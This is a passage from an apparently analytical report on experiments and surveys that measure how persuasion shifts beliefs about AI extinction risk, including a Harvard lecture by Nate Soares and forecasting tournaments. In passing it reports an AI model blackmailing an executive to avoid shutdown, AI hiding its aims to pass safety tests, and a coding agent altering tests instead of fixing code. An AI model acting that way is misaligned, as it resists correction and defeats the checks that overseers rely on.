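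The exception is the second experiment, where readers of extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower. The distraction hypothesis predicts such a drop, but this one narrowly missed statistical significance (adjusted p = 0.051). The larger third experiment found no drop. Its coefficients and p-values imply that a fall of more than about 0.2 points on any of the three ten-point ratings of immediate harm would be hard to reconcile with the data. But half the participants in the second experiment were British and none in the third were, so extinction headlines may still have this effect on British readers.

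### Ratings cost nothing

Hoes and Gilardi conclude that the warnings do not distract people from immediate harms, and some readers have treated this as settled. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* reports that Hoes checked the distraction claim and that it "simply is not true". Hoes was more cautious in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" take attention away from present problems.

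The caution is justified because a participant can rate bias, job losses and extinction 9 out of 10 each, while a minister with one bill to pass or a foundation with one grant to give has to choose. If attention is limited in the same way, the experiments could miss the distraction from other risks entirely. The first two experiments also asked people to rank risks by impact and invited them to sign a petition for responsible AI development. Those measures come closer to a choice, but the article's main text focuses on the ratings.

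Critics are also often concerned with institutions rather than newspaper readers. In one version of the argument discussed in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), talk of existential risk increases hype and investment in AI, and the hype then distracts from present harms. The paper objects that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the worry, and that even if the talk did cause the hype, it would not follow that anybody neglected present harms as a result. In another version, technology executives push back against regulation while recommending that companies regulate themselves, which the paper accepts certainly could distract from present harms. A survey of headline readers cannot test either version. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly concludes that the experiments are evidence against distraction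 in individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

The other headline result, that people worry much more about present harms than about extinction, also needs care. Participants rated immediate harms higher on capability and likelihood. AI systems already spread misinformation and make biased decisions, so people should rate these harms as more likely in the next ten years than a catastrophe. The ratings don't show which problem people want solved first. Tests of campaign messages come closer to measuring that, and *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) found that existential risk ranked lowest as a theme.

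Participants rated the impact of existential and immediate risks about equally. If they had taken the question literally, they should have rated a catastrophe for humanity far higher than biased software. Perhaps they gave any serious risk a high number, or could not separate the size of an outcome from how likely it seemed. Either way, the impact ratings are a crude measure, and small changes in them, such as the fall in the second experiment, are hard to interpret.

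### The "Doomsday" packet

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave people seven to eight pages to read, much more than five headlines. The researchers, from New York University and Boston University, mainly wanted to know whether describing AI in human terms changes how people see it. They added a fifth group, which they called Doomsday, to check that a single reading session could change anybody's views.

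Researchers recruited 900 Americans without a computer science or AI background between January and May 2026. Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading a packet of three articles, and took a nine-question comprehension test along the way. The researchers dropped anyone who got fewer than seven right, which left 815 people, 97 of them in the Doomsday group.

The Doomsday readers got excerpts from three real publications:

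- a white paper from the Center for AI Safety, an advocacy and research group, on how AI systems might drift from their goals, seek power and deceive their overseers
- the New York Times report on Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, leaving Google to speak freely about its dangers
- an account by the AI company Anthropic of a simulation in which its model Claude threatened to reveal an executive's affair to avoid being shut down

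Afterwards, these readers rated AI's effect on society 0.40 points less favourably on a five-point scale. Their confidence in safety testing fell by 0.32 points.

To judge whether such changes were more than noise, Hou and colleagues calculated Bayes factors. A Bayes factor is a likelihood ratio, like the one used earlier for updating beliefs. Here it compares how probable the data are if the packet changed the average answer with how probable they are if it didn't. The calculation requires an assumption about the size of the change. For the five-point questions, the researchers assumed that it would typically be about half a point or less, in either direction. They treated a factor between 1/3 and 3 as inconclusive, above 3 as moderate evidence of a change, and above 10 as strong evidence.

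The Bayes factor for safety testing was 36.87. Someone who had given even odds that the packet would change this view should now be 97% sure that the average moved. The factor for society was 147,324, which leaves almost no doubt. It is about 4,000 times larger, yet the two changes were of similar size, because a Bayes factor measures how strongly the data support a change, not how large the change was. It also cannot separate a change of mind from a demand effect.

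The evidence favoured no change in how much people blame the users of AI systems when something goes wrong (Bayes factor 4.83) or how much they blame the developers (3.27). It was inconclusive on blame for the AI system itself. The evidence also favoured no change on a combined measure of whether AI will replace human workers (7.01).

That last result may hide changes in individual answers, because the combined measure adds up six questions and a frightening text could push the answers in opposite directions. Some questions ask what AI will be able to do, and others ask what the participant would want. After the Doomsday packet, the share who thought AI would put human experts out of a job rose by about 9 percentage points, while the share who would rather have an AI system manage their medical care fell by about 6. Neither change was conclusive, though the first came close with a factor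 of 2.60. A person who finds AI more threatening could easily give both answers, which would cancel out in the total.

The pattern suggests that people attended to what they read. The white paper argues that an AI system might hide its aims to pass safety tests, much as Volkswagen's cars cheated on emissions tests. Its readers lost confidence in testing. Views about who is to blame when a restaurant's chatbot gives a customer the wrong opening hours barely changed, and the packet has little to do with that question.

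### Does the wording matter?

The other four groups read neutral explanatory articles, two groups about large language models (the technology behind chatbots) and two about recommendation systems such as Netflix's. For each subject, one group read a version that described the systems in human terms, and the other read the same content without those terms. For instance, one version said that nobody understands "how they think", while the other said that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them".

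The wording made almost no difference. With both topics combined, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 measures and was inconclusive on the last, whether AI will match human teachers. Hou and colleagues conclude that substance may matter more than style. Hoes and Gilardi's study offers some indirect support, because ratings still changed when their headlines differed in topic and ChatGPT kept the style constant.

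However, human-like wording is only one feature of style, and the researchers tested it only in neutral texts, where a phrase like "how they think" has little room to influence readers. The Doomsday packet uses the same kind of language to describe a system that schemes and threatens, and the researchers left that language unedited. That packet also differed from the others in topic, tone and famous names, so its effect can't be credited to its arguments alone. A direct test of the wording would be to rewrite the blackmail story without human terms and give each version to half the readers.

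Participants also described a picture of a chatbot conversation before and after reading, and a language model counted the human-like phrases in their descriptions. Hou and colleagues report strong evidence that the Doomsday readers used more of them afterwards, but the Bayes factor they print, 2.671, is inconclusive by their own thresholds. The number might be a misprint for 2,671, though the neighbouring factors also have three decimal places, which suggests that the number is right and the description is wrong. Anyone could check this quickly, because the researchers have published their data.

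### Mood and the claim itself

The Doomsday packet's main arguments are about humans losing control of AI, but Hou and colleagues found no conclusive effect on readers' views about this. Agreement that humans might lose control even fell slightly, by 0.14 points. Taken at face value, the packet worsened people's general view of AI without convincing them of its main arguments.

But the researchers compared the Doomsday group only with its own earlier answers, and they changed the questions about control between the two surveys. Before reading, participants judged mild statements, such as that people may come to rely too much on AI for important decisions. Afterwards they judged stronger ones, such as that humans may no longer be able to turn advanced systems off. Agreement would probably have dropped whatever participants had read.

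The groups that read neutral packets show how large that drop was. The table gives the change in each average, as a range where two packets covered the same subject.

| Question | Recommendation systems | Language models | Doomsday |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is good for society | +0.05 to +0.10 | +0.13 | −0.40 |
| Safety testing works | +0.13 to +0.16 | +0.18 to +0.27 | −0.32 |
| Humans may lose control | −0.69 to −0.75 | −0.29 to −0.41 | −0.14 |

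The Doomsday readers ended up about 0.6 points more inclined to think humans may lose control than readers of articles about recommendation systems. The two groups' views of society and of safety testing also differed by about half a point. The specific belief may therefore have shifted as much as the general mood.

The gap on control between the Doomsday readers and the language-model readers is only about 0.2 points, and much less certain. The language-model packets were not wholly neutral on this subject, because they emphasised how little anyone understands these systems, and one of the later statements was that AI may act in ways nobody fully understands. The recommendation packets are probably a cleaner comparison. Hou and colleagues did not make that comparison for the Doomsday group, and only 97 people read the Doomsday packet, so the experiment needs repeating with identical questions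 before and after reading.

The change in mood is the firmer result, because participants answered the same question about society before and after reading. Their view worsened after the Doomsday packet and improved slightly after every other one. They gave their second answer minutes after reading, and the survey had no question about how likely AI is to cause human extinction.

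## A public lecture at Harvard, with surveys before and after

Before and after an hour-long public event, Kestin and Soares asked the audience how likely extinction is. The event exposed people to the arguments for much longer than a headline or a packet would. Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on keeping AI aligned with human goals. On 11 March 2026 he spoke at the Harvard Science Center about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He talked for about 13 minutes, then took questions from Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, for about 35 minutes and from the audience for another 13.

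According to *Nate Soares makes the case against artificial superintelligence* (2026), a report in MIT's student newspaper, The Tech, Soares argued that developers grow AI systems through training without knowing what goes on inside them, and that the systems then pursue stand-ins for what people want. His example was a coding agent that, when told to fix failing code, sometimes changes the tests instead. He wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI better than humans at every mental task, while keeping chatbots and self-driving cars.

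Kestin raised objections he had collected from colleagues and AI safety researchers to make the conversation two-sided. For instance, he asked whether language models might be easier to align than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from human data.

About 180 people attended. Of these, 129 answered the first survey and 113 the second, but only 89 answered both.

### The question and its seven ranges

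Attendees estimated the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe ..." of humanity. The wording comes from the 2023 survey of AI researchers. Kestin and Soares added an instruction to assume that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention". They also offered seven ranges instead of letting attendees give any number, and counted each answer as the midpoint of its range.

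| Range | Label | Counted as |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | very unlikely or impossible | 2.5% |
| 5–20% | unlikely | 12.5% |
| 20–40% | possible but unlikely | 30% |
| 40–60% | roughly a coin flip | 50% |
| 60–80% | more likely than not | 70% |
| 80–95% | very likely | 87.5% |
| Above 95% | near certain | 97.5% |

The added assumption makes the answers conditional. Soares told the audience that there is still time to change course, and that people who think he is predicting doom overlook the "If" in his title. Someone who believed all of this could leave with a higher answer to the survey question but a lower estimate of how likely a catastrophe is overall, which the survey would not measure.

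### How far the audience moved

The mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Calculated from the means, the likelihood ratio is about 1.3, which is between the ratios for the AI Impacts poll (1.07) and the Existential Risk Observatory's news items (1.6).

The median moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which Kestin and Soares report as a rise from 50% to 70%. But the median on this scale can take only seven values, so it can jump 20 points when the middle respondent moves up one range. The mean is a better guide to the size of the change.

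Of the 89 people, 29 moved to a higher range, 6 moved to a lower one and 54 stayed where they were. This means 61% did not change their answer after an hour, compared with 65% after a few lines of text in the AI Impacts poll, though the wide ranges probably hid some small changes. The results differed more in the direction people moved. At Harvard, almost five people went up for each one who went down, compared with about four for every three in the poll.

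Some of the 29 must have moved by more than one range. The midpoints of neighbouring ranges are at most 20 points apart, so if each of them had moved only one range, the mean could have risen by at most 5.8 points. Careless clicking near a boundary therefore doesn't explain the result.

Before the lecture, 93% of respondents already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. That left little room for a rise, but the share who agreed strongly went from 73% to 85%.

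### Newcomers and experts

After the event, attendees reported how much they had previously heard or read about arguments that advanced AI could pose an existential risk. Those who had heard or read less changed their views more.

| Previous familiarity | People | Up | Same | Down | Mean change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 6 | 0 | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 16 | 3 | +10 |
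| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 24 | 1 | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 8 | 2 | −4 |

The one remaining attendee had heard nothing at all and moved up.

This pattern is roughly what sound updating would produce, since people who already knew Soares's arguments had little reason to change their minds. If each group began near the overall average, newcomers updated as if the event were evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 1.6, compared with about 1.1 for people who had already heard a great deal. Messages on other subjects also tend to change people's minds most when the subject is unfamiliar.

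The starting estimates fit this account less well. If hearing the arguments permanently raised a person's estimate by 12 points, people who had heard them before should have arrived with higher estimates than newcomers. But Kestin and Soares found no significant relation between familiarity and estimates before the event, and afterwards the less familiar people tended to give higher estimates. Perhaps the effect of a first lecture fades, or people who read further find objections that bring their estimates back down. The newcomers may also have been unusual to begin with, since most people who know little about AI risk would not attend a lecture on it.

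The evidence about experts is much weaker. Two of the ten moved down and none moved up. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better placed to engage with Kestin's objections, but they call the finding tentative. If people who moved were equally likely to go up or down, two would both move down a quarter of the time, so those two moves are very little evidence. The absence of upward moves is slightly more informative. If the experts had been as likely to move up as the people who had heard a great deal, there would have been about an 8% chance that none of the ten did. The experts were also self-described.

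Asking about familiarity only after the lecture creates another problem. Someone whose estimate jumped may conclude that they hadn't known much before, while someone who was unmoved may feel that they had already heard the arguments. People who reported less familiarity would then show larger changes even if familiarity made no difference. Asking the question in the first survey would have prevented this.

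### Confidence after an hour

Attendees rated their confidence in their estimates from 1, a pure guess, to 5, a "firm, unchangeable view". Average confidence rose from 2.72 to 3.02, and the share who were very or completely confident rose from 17% to 28%. Among people who had known only a little, the average rose by 0.80. Kestin and Soares interpret the link between rising estimates and rising confidence as a sign of greater clarity.

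That may be right, since someone who starts with a guess and then hears an hour of argument has more to base an answer on and should be more confident. Average confidence afterwards was only at the middle of the scale, so most of the audience were not claiming certainty.

But people can become more confident because they have heard only part of a case. Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024), in *The illusion of information adequacy*, gave 1,261 Americans an article about a school whose water supply was drying up, and asked whether it should merge with another school. Some read three arguments on each side, while others read only the three for merging or the three against. People who had read one side thought their information as adequate as those who had read both, and were more confident in their recommendation (71 against 65 on a scale of 0 to 100). When some of the people who had read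 one side went on to read the other, their confidence fell to 67.

At Harvard, a moderator raised objections and Soares answered them, but nobody on stage had the job of rebutting his answers. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) had two speakers arguing that AI poses an existential threat and two arguing against. Karl von Wendt's *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (2023) reports that 67% of the audience agreed with the idea before the debate and 64% did afterwards, although 92% had said they might change their minds. The voting system broke down, so the organisers collected the final votes by email, and the 3-point drop could easily be noise. A yes-or-no vote would also miss someone whose confidence rose from 55% to 75%. Still, the debate gives no sign of the rise that Kestin and Soares measured.

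Beginners can also become overconfident after learning a little. In experiments for *Overconfidence among beginners* (2018), people learned to diagnose invented "zombie diseases" from symptoms. They started out modest, but after a few cases they formed theories full of errors, and their confidence grew faster than their accuracy. Later cases challenged the theories, and confidence levelled off for a while. A newcomer to AI risk gets no such feedback, because nobody can tell them whether their estimate of the risk of extinction is right.

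In *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (2019), Kestin, with Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues, randomly assigned physics students to lectures by highly rated instructors or to classes where they took an active part. The students in the lectures felt that they had learned more, but they had learned less. Medical students in a later trial, *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, did not make this mistake, and the researchers suggest that advanced students may be better judges of their own learning. If so, the newcomers at Harvard were the least reliable judges of how much they had learned.

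The rise in newcomers' confidence is therefore more a mild warning than a sign of calibration. A short quiz would have been more informative. Some extra confidence would have been justified for newcomers who could state the best objection to Soares's argument and explain why it did or did not persuade them.

### What else could have raised the answers

The survey had no control group, so it is unknown how many attendees would have changed their answers after an hour of something else. The audience was also self-selected. The event announcement, Harvard University's *Harvard Science Book Talk* (2026), described humanity as "on the path to extinction" and said that a superintelligence "would crush us". People who came after reading this began with a median of 50%, compared with 5% for AI researchers in 2023. Kestin and Soares attribute the gap to self-selection, their added assumption, the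 answer ranges and more than two years of AI progress. Self-selection doesn't invalidate a comparison of the same people before and after, but it makes the result a poor guide to how the lecture would affect people who would never have come.

Another 40 people answered only the first survey. Perhaps they left early or were not interested enough in the talk to answer again. If none of them changed their minds, the average rise across everyone who took the first survey would be 4.4 points instead of 6.4.

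Demand effects are harder to estimate. The attendees knew that the researchers would compare their views before and after, and they gave their second answers right after hearing a speaker who had written the book and later co-wrote the study. Anonymous polling only partly reduced the pressure to agree with him. Kestin and Soares also cite the rise in confidence as evidence that beliefs really changed, but someone who wants to go along with a speaker can report more confidence as well as a changed view. The researchers did not survey the attendees again later, when the pressure would have been gone.

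Kestin and Soares also report a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 for the upward movement. It compares two explanations of the 35 changed answers, one in which each person was equally likely to move up or down, and one in which each had a 29-in-35 chance of moving up. It has nothing to do with how dangerous AI is. The second explanation can never fit worse than the first, because its probability was set to the share of people who did move up. If a fair coin lands tails twice, the same method favours a coin that always lands tails by 4 to 1, which is the ratio they report for the two experts who moved down.

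A stricter method treats every chance of moving up, from 0% to 100%, as equally likely beforehand, instead of basing the second hypothesis on the observed results. The overall ratio then falls from 3,734 to about 590, the ratio for newcomers from 512 to about 51, and the ratio for experts from 4 to 1.3. The audience's answers almost certainly moved up by more than chance would explain, but politeness would produce the same pattern as persuasion.

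### A randomised version

Political scientists have run a live event as a randomised experiment. In 2008, Minozzi, Neblo and colleagues randomly assigned 462 people to an online question session with the US senator Carl Levin about the treatment of terrorism suspects, and gave a control group only background reading (*Field experiment evidence of substantive, attributional, and behavioral persuasion*, 2015). Only 175 of those invited attended. Comparing them with the control group would have reintroduced self-selection, so the researchers used the random invitation to estimate the effect of attending. With 38% attendance, for example, a 2-point gap between the invited and uninvited groups would imply an effect of about 5 points on those who came.

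The researchers also asked about closing the Guantánamo detention camp, which the session did not cover. Attendees moved towards Levin's view on waterboarding, which came up often, but not on Guantánamo. If they had only wanted to please him, we would expect them to have moved on both. The researchers surveyed people a week after the session and again three months later, by which time the estimated gain in Levin's approval had roughly halved.

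A similar trial of a lecture on AI risk would be practical. Soares spoke again the next day, as Harvard Law School's *A Conversation with Nate Soares* (2026) announced. Organisers could randomly assign volunteers to one of two such dates and survey everyone on the night between them, using the people still waiting as the control group. To measure whether any change in views lasted, they would have to keep the control group waiting for several weeks.

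Other volunteers could hear an equally good speaker on an unrelated subject, or hear Soares debate a committed opponent, which would show how much the results depend on who answers the objections. The first survey should ask about familiarity and let people type any number. A question about some other risk, such as pandemics, could serve the same purpose as Levin's question about Guantánamo.

If individual changes varied about as much as they seem to have at Harvard, with a standard deviation of perhaps 14 points, the trial would usually detect an effect of 6 points with 90 people per group. Detecting an effect of 3 points as reliably would take about 350 per group.

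## Weeks of debate among forecasters and days of deliberation among citizens

The Harvard audience listened to about an hour of argument. The Forecasting Research Institute has twice paid people to argue about AI risk for weeks or months. The participants were forecasters and experts, not laypeople, so the results put at best a rough bound on how far argument might move laypeople. Someone with no settled view may well move further, as the newcomers at Harvard did.

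### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 forecasters. About half were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or existential risk in general. Forecasters first worked alone, then in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments.

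Forecasts about 2100 can't be checked for accuracy until then. Hadshar explains in an overview of the AI forecasts, written with the institute, that the organisers therefore used "reciprocal scoring" for questions about the years after 2030. Forecasters gave their own estimates and also predicted what the experts and the superforecasters would say, and the most accurate predictions earned the highest scores. Forecasters could therefore score well by knowing what the other side thought, without agreeing with it. The organisers also gave prizes for written arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

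The table shows the median forecasts for AI. A catastrophe here means that more than 10% of humanity dies within five years, and extinction means that fewer than 5,000 people are left.

| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
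| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The median superforecaster would have needed evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 8 to reach the median expert's estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100. The discussions did not provide evidence that strong, and the Forecasting Research Institute reported that even the most active participants seldom changed their minds.

Both groups are less representative than their titles suggest. Only about 30 AI experts answered these questions. Some 42% of all the experts in the tournament had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where AI risk is a common concern, compared with 9% of superforecasters. One reader of the results pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and suspected that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange conclusions. They may instead have been unusually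 committed to the subject.

People could give a low estimate and still care about the risk. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 or 100 new researchers among the various risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. A measure of persuasion based only on probabilities would not show this agreement.

Some participants later blamed the tournament's format for part of the failure. One recalled that feedback often took more than a week to arrive, by which time they had forgotten their own reasoning, and that their teammates were "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames". Another said they had never had a mind-changing conversation in a comment thread and wanted video calls. A third wondered whether strong team identities had made both sides more stubborn. These are the recollections of a handful of people, but the institute's next project addressed several of their complaints.

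### How the short-run forecasts turned out

The tournament also asked about nearer events, and 38 of its 172 questions now have answers, four of them about AI. The table, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, shows the probability each group assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
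| Score reached on MMLU, a test of knowledge across many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. The median superforecaster had expected an Olympiad gold in 2035 and the median expert in 2030.

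For each outcome, dividing the experts' probability by the superforecasters' gives a likelihood ratio between about 2 and 4. All four outcomes resulted from the same surge in language models, so they count as little more than one piece of evidence that the experts understood AI progress better. The combined ratio may be nearer 4 than 65, which is roughly the product of the four ratios and would be strong evidence if the outcomes were independent.

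Knowing how fast AI will progress would also settle only part of the dispute about extinction. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can fully substitute for human labour, arrives by 2070. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%. The experts' median had been about nine times the superforecasters' and was now six times, so most of the gap was about what powerful AI would do once it existed.

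Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The experts were more accurate on AI but not on other topics, partly because forecasters expected too much of green technology and the experts expected the most. For 2024, the median expert predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram and the median superforecaster predicted $4.50, but it cost $7.50. These were mostly different experts from the ones who forecast AI, but in both fields the specialists expected faster change than the generalists did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on hydrogen.

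Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. They did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have ranked around the 3rd percentile of the tournament. A layperson who judges forecasters by their track records, as Goldman recommended, can conclude that both groups are better short-run forecasters than most people. But these track records do not help in choosing between the two groups' estimates of extinction risk, because the institute found no significant correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of any long-run risk.

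### Eight weeks on each other's arguments

Critics of the tournament suspected that superforecasters had never properly heard the case for AI risk, or that the experts had spent too much time with people who agreed with them. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tested these suspicions in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, working with 22 people who disagreed strongly in April and May 2023.

The 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. The 11 people in the "concerned" group were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew AI well, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study. The sceptics read a series of essays on why this century might matter more than any other, and questioned specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks, each participant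 had a video call with someone from the other group. The two had to summarise each other's views, then look for questions that might settle their disagreement. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

They estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The researchers defined such a catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. This definition is narrower than the one used elsewhere in this report because it excludes a future in which humans survive under the permanent control of AI.

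| Group | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

Measured in odds, the median concerned participant's estimate was about 330 times the median sceptic's at the start and about 210 times at the end. Little of this narrowing came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4 that spring. One cited a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arrived, which might have come from the discussions. Five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered them, not counting one who corrected a typo. The sceptics' median rose while their mean fell.

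The two sides understood each other's reasoning. At the end, everyone listed the best arguments for both positions. The sceptics' case was that many things would have to go wrong in a short time, that killing everybody is hard, and that theoretical arguments deserve little weight without real examples. The concerned participants described this case in nearly the same terms, and the sceptics described the concerned participants' case about as well. Rosenberg and colleagues take this as moderate evidence against the idea that people disagree because they have not engaged with the arguments, though they allow that there may be a deeper kind of understanding that takes longer to reach.

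### What would have changed their minds

The participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas for "cruxes", events whose outcome would change people's estimates and would mostly be known by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues ranked them by how much an event would change someone's estimate and how likely the person thought it was. An event makes a poor crux if it would transform someone's views but will almost certainly never happen, because the person can expect to learn almost nothing by waiting to see whether it does.

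The table gives median answers on five of the events. Before any of these events, the sceptics' median estimate of existential catastrophe was 0.1% and the concerned group's was 25%.

| Event by 2030 | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: risk if it happens | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 1% | 1% | 25% | 25% |
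| The median superforecaster puts AI extinction at 5% or more | 5% | 1% | 30% | 28% |
| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their estimates | 3% | 0.1% | 20% | 6% |
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to AI alignment | 5% | 0.1% | 5% | 2% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for a year | 2% | 0.2% | 11.5% | 40% |

The first event did most to reduce disagreement. In one typical pair, the sceptic's estimate was 0.2% and the concerned participant's was 22.9%. If evaluators found these abilities, the concerned participant would rise to 30.5% and the sceptic would barely move, so the gap would widen. If they did not, the concerned participant would fall to 19.4%. Both thought the second result more likely, so on average they could expect the best question anyone found for this pair to narrow the gap by just over a percentage point, or about 5%.

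A sceptic who says that nothing is likely to change their mind much is being consistent, whether or not their starting estimate was sensible. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently think they have more than a 10% chance of ever raising that estimate to 1%, because otherwise their current estimate should already be higher.

Each group's most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The five researchers in the third row include Nate Soares, the speaker at Harvard. If three of the five halved their estimates, the concerned group's median would fall to 6%, while the median sceptic's estimate would not change. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants assumed that people they trust would only change their minds after seeing good evidence, and were not planning simply to copy them. That is a sensible way to use other people's judgement, but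 if everyone in a group waits for the others to change their minds first, the group could keep its view long after the evidence has stopped supporting it.

Some popular topics of debate made no difference to the median person on either side. These included whether American economic growth would average 4% or more, whether AI risk would become a partisan issue, and whether the government would require testing before release.

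People may not be good at predicting what would change their minds. The researchers asked twice about a scenario in which AI kills large and growing numbers of people in a pair of incidents. After about ten minutes' thought, the concerned group's median estimate of the chance of catastrophe in that scenario was 37%. After about an hour, it was 17%, below their starting estimate. Perhaps they had realised that such incidents might provoke a strong response from governments. Concerned participants also expected new AI policies to change their estimates very little, yet several cited policy when they lowered their estimates.

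### What they still disagreed about

Both groups thought AI would probably exceed human performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned participants. The groups disagreed about how quickly such systems would become dominant, whether the systems would develop goals that lead to human deaths, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The median forecast for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics. Three of the 11 sceptics said this would never happen.

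The groups were much closer on a wider set of bad outcomes, which included extinction, the loss of half the world's population and a collapse in human well-being.

| When AI causes such an outcome | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time up to 3023 | 40% | 30% |

Rosenberg and colleagues see this as substantial evidence that much of the disagreement is about timing. I would put less weight on it, because the sceptics' total depends on a 20% estimate for a period of more than 800 years, and they stressed that they couldn't forecast that far ahead. Still, a layperson who hears that sceptics put the risk at 0.1% would probably not guess that the same people see a 30% chance of an AI disaster within a thousand years.

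### Stubbornness or different starting points

Karger and colleagues suspect that the tournament's participants were partly looking for evidence to confirm what they already thought. They reason that a careful Bayesian would have learned something from four months of other people's arguments, while someone protecting a view risks little when nobody will check the answer until 2100. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, when being wrong could embarrass them. They also overestimated how worried other people were.

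The first finding has a more innocent explanation. Someone who thinks AI will become dangerous only after it surpasses humans would give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and extreme ones for 2100 without trying to avoid embarrassment. Misjudging other people's opinions is harder to excuse, and it suggests that the most worried participants had spent too much time with people who agreed with them. But that mistake reflects their understanding of other people more than their ability to assess the evidence on AI.

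*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes a theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann, which holds that rational people who start with identical prior beliefs, and who all know one another's current estimates, cannot go on disagreeing. The participants kept disagreeing, so at least one of these conditions must have failed. They may not have been fully rational, their priors may have differed, or they may not have trusted one another's reasoning enough to treat it as rational. The theorem does not show which condition failed, but identical priors are a doubtful assumption even for very sensible people.

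In the 2023 project, the priors clearly did differ. One concerned participant explained that sceptics list the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out and multiply their probabilities, while concerned people list the things that must go right for humanity to survive and multiply those. As an invented example, suppose both people list five steps and give each a 50% chance. The sceptic's method gives about a 3% chance of extinction, and the concerned person's gives about 97%. They disagree about what happens by default, and that depends on whether the best comparison is with earlier technologies, which mostly changed the world slowly, or with the arrival of humans, which was often fatal for other large mammals. The arguments in the calls could not settle which comparison is better.

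The sceptics had also been through the tournament already, so most of what they heard in 2023 can't have been new. Hearing it again should have barely changed their forecasts, with a likelihood ratio close to 1, and their median moved as if the ratio were 1.2. When something new did happen in the world, several of the concerned participants moved towards the sceptics, which people who were only defending a position would have had no reason to do.

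I think different starting points explain most of the 2023 result. Stubbornness is a more plausible explanation for the tournament, where some participants were presumably hearing the arguments for the first time and still moved very little. But they may have discounted clever arguments as a deliberate policy, which Scott Alexander defends under the name "epistemic learned helplessness". Superforecasters do not seem to dismiss every danger from AI, since their median estimate for a smaller AI disaster in the 2026 survey was higher than the experts'.

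Disputes in which both sides can collect data are a useful comparison. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, scholars who had run joint studies with their opponents reported whether anyone's beliefs had changed. About 34% said they had, 24% said they had not, and 41% said it was complicated, often because each side had learned when its own theory held. The scholars were describing their own collaborations, which may make the results look better than they were. But the AI forecasters had no equivalent of these scholars' experiments, which produced results that neither side could have predicted from the other's arguments.

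### Putting the question to citizens

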